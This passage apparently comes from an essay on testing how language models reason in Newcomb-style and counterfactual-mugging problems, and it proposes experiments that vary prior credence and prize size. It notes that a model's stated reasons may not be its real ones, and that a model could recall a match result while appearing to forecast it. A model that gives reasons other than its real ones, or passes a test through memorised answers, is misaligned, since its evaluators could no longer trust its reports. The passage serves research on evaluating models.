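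A model's answer to one puzzle may not carry over to another. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* mentions pilot results in which models cooperated with a copy of themselves less often than they took one box, although the two problems have much the same structure. It also cautions that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), models typically settled on an action around the middle of their written reasoning, after switching preference six times on average. A model that cites the even odds before the toss may therefore have decided to pay before it wrote that reason.

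The football game offers a better test, because researchers can vary the earlier credence. Suppose they give a model match previews that make a home win more or less likely, then tell it that the home team lost and that Omega wants $100. With a prize of $120, a model that acts on its earlier credence should pay if the preview supports a credence of 0.5 and refuse if it supports 0.4. With a prize of $1,000, it should pay at 0.4 and refuse at 0.05. A model with a habit of paying will pay in all four cases, and one that acts only on its present credences will never pay. Researchers can also change the margin of defeat from one goal to five while keeping the preview the same. If the model's choice changes, hindsight is affecting its estimate.

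A habit of paying may be good enough if every game the agent faces resembles the ones in training. An agent trained only on fair coins and $10,000 prizes has no incentive to learn anything else, and it will keep paying when the prize is too small or a home win was always unlikely. Training on many different games, with credit for the predicted choices, would favour an agent that works out the earlier probability from the information available before the event. The trainer would also have to use matches played after the model's training data ended. Otherwise the model could remember a result while appearing to forecast it, and learn to pay for the wrong reasons.
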